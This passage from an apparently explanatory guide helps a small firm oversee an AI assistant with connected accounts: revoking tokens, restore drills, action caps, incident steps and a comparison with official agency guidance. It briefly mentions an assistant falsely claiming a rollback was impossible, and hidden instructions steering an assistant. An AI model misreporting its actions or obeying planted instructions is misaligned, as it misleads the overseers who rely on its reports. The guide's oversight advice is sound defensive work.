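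Disconnecting a service in the assistant's settings may leave consent in place on the service's side. To revoke access, an administrator removes the app's permission in Entra, or in the accounting package's list of connected apps. A token issued earlier may still work until it expires, so the administrator should repeat a request that used to work and confirm that it now fails. Two people need to know how to do this, so that the firm can still stop the assistant when the office manager is on holiday.

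### The restore drill

Once a quarter, someone runs a timed restore drill. A reasonable drill has four parts: move 20 misplaced files back, recover a deleted email, undo a change to the price list after a colleague has made later edits, and restore one customer record from the latest export. The third part is most likely to go wrong, because restoring the whole earlier file erases the colleague's edits.

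The drill also shows whether the caps are right. The firm set its cap at 200 files because it guessed that moving each one back would take 30 seconds, or 100 minutes in total. Suppose the drill takes 30 minutes for 20 files, or a minute and a half each. Moving back 200 files would then take five hours. If the owner will accept only two hours, the cap has to fall to 80 files.

Upkeep for the whole configuration might take 20 hours a year:

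- ten minutes every Friday checking the recycle bin and the number of drafts
- an hour for each quarterly drill
- fifteen minutes a month on new actions
- two hours twice a year on the list of connections

This is a guess, and the first year will take longer because of the file sharing.

### The first hour after a wrong action

The first step depends on what happened. If the assistant is still moving files, the first step is to stop it. If a customer has received another customer's prices, a quick phone call may keep the recipient from opening the attachment, but stopping the assistant won't help. If a thief may have the token, the first step is to revoke it, because closing the assistant doesn't prevent the thief from using it.

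For most cases, this order works:

1. Stop the assistant. Whoever notices the problem ends the task, and an administrator disables the connector for everyone. Nobody needs permission to do this, and nobody should lose face if it turns out to be a false alarm.
2. Revoke access at the source if the cause is unclear. Reconnecting later takes a few minutes.
3. Save the evidence. Someone copies the conversation, including any list of tool calls, and exports the service's log. Deleting an embarrassing chat at this point could destroy the only record of what the assistant read.
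4. Work out what changed from the service's log. The assistant's own account may be wrong, as the Replit user found when it said a rollback was impossible.
5. Look up the recovery deadlines and protect whatever will disappear first. After that, restore in small batches, checking whether colleagues have edited anything since.
6. Tell the people affected. If personal data has left the firm, the law may set a short deadline for reporting it, so the regulator's contact details belong in the same spreadsheet as the connections.

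The firm shouldn't ask the assistant to repair its own mistake. If a hidden instruction caused the mistake, that instruction may still be in the session. A second round of changes would also make the log harder to follow.

Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI* reports that the NCSC also advises organisations to make sure they can always "pull the plug" on an agent. The article quotes Harshil Parikh, a vice president at the security company Checkmarx, who compares an agent to a new user who works nights and weekends, and says "someone has to be able to stop it immediately, without a meeting". In a firm of 25, a more common obstacle than the meeting is that the only person with the administrator's password is unavailable.

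### How the configuration compares with official guidance

The six-agency guidance supports the general approach. It recommends starting with low-risk tasks and expanding access gradually, classifying actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and putting reversibility ahead of efficiency. It also says the operator, never the agent, should decide when to ask a person.

The agencies' guidance recommends using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. This configuration doesn't follow that recommendation, because customers' email and unpaid invoices are moderately sensitive. Following it strictly would limit the firm to using the assistant for tasks like tidying brochures and perhaps some scheduling. An owner can reasonably accept more risk when the assistant can't send or delete anything, but should know that this goes beyond what the agencies advise. A clinic or a law firm would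 have much less reason to accept that risk.

Other parts of the guidance require staff the firm doesn't have. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners wrote it for government, critical infrastructure and industry, and much of it is aimed at developers and vendors.

| Recommendation | What the firm does | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Give each agent its own identity, with its own keys | Separate accounts for reminders and tidying | Inbox and calendar work runs under employees' names |
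| Use credentials that expire when the job ends | Disconnects the tidying account after each run | Other connections last for months |
| Monitor all of an agent's operations continuously | Checks on Fridays | Anyone watching on the other days |
| Run exercises in which testers attack the system | Tests one permitted and one forbidden item | People who know how to attack an assistant |
| Keep agents from writing to the logs | Relies on logs held by Microsoft and the accounting package | Any check of how the vendors protect their own logs |

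The firm can ask the vendor about some of these, such as how long its tokens last and whether outside testers have attacked the product. It can't hire the people, so it compensates with tighter limits on what the assistant can do between one Friday and the next.

The NCSC's latest advice, a blog post published on 20 August 2026, is provisional. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that formal guidance will eventually replace it. *Cyber roundup*, from the accountants' institute ICAEW, says the post is also meant for small and medium organisations, specifically for the people there who build the environments in which agents operate. The post's first technical recommendation is to run every agent in a sandbox, a closed environment that controls what the agent can communicate with. A firm that rents its assistant can't build a sandbox, but allowing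 few connectors and no web access is a rough substitute. The firm depends on the vendor for the rest.

The US standards agency NIST offered small firms less guidance at the start of the year. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards could apply to agents. It was a draft concept paper, open for comment until April, and contains no settings for an office manager to copy.

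The Australian Cyber Security Centre has a separate guide for small firms, written with New Zealand's cyber security agency and an Australian small-business association. It is readable, and a firm can follow it without security staff. Its nine-point checklist covers topics such as who owns the data, whether the vendor trains models on it and how to check the output. The checklist suits a chatbot that staff paste text into, but it doesn't cover which scopes a connector holds or whether the firm can undo the connector's actions. An owner could complete it and still have an assistant with permission to delete the whole mailbox.

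techUK's *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them* reports that the UK government announced a £2.4 million fund in November 2026. The fund gives small and medium firms 75% off a new certification under Cyber Essentials, the government's scheme for basic security protections. The article also says that most successful attacks among the 337 incidents in the NCSC's annual review used familiar weaknesses. If the building-supplies firm still has old software and weak passwords, the office manager should probably fix those before setting up a second assistant.
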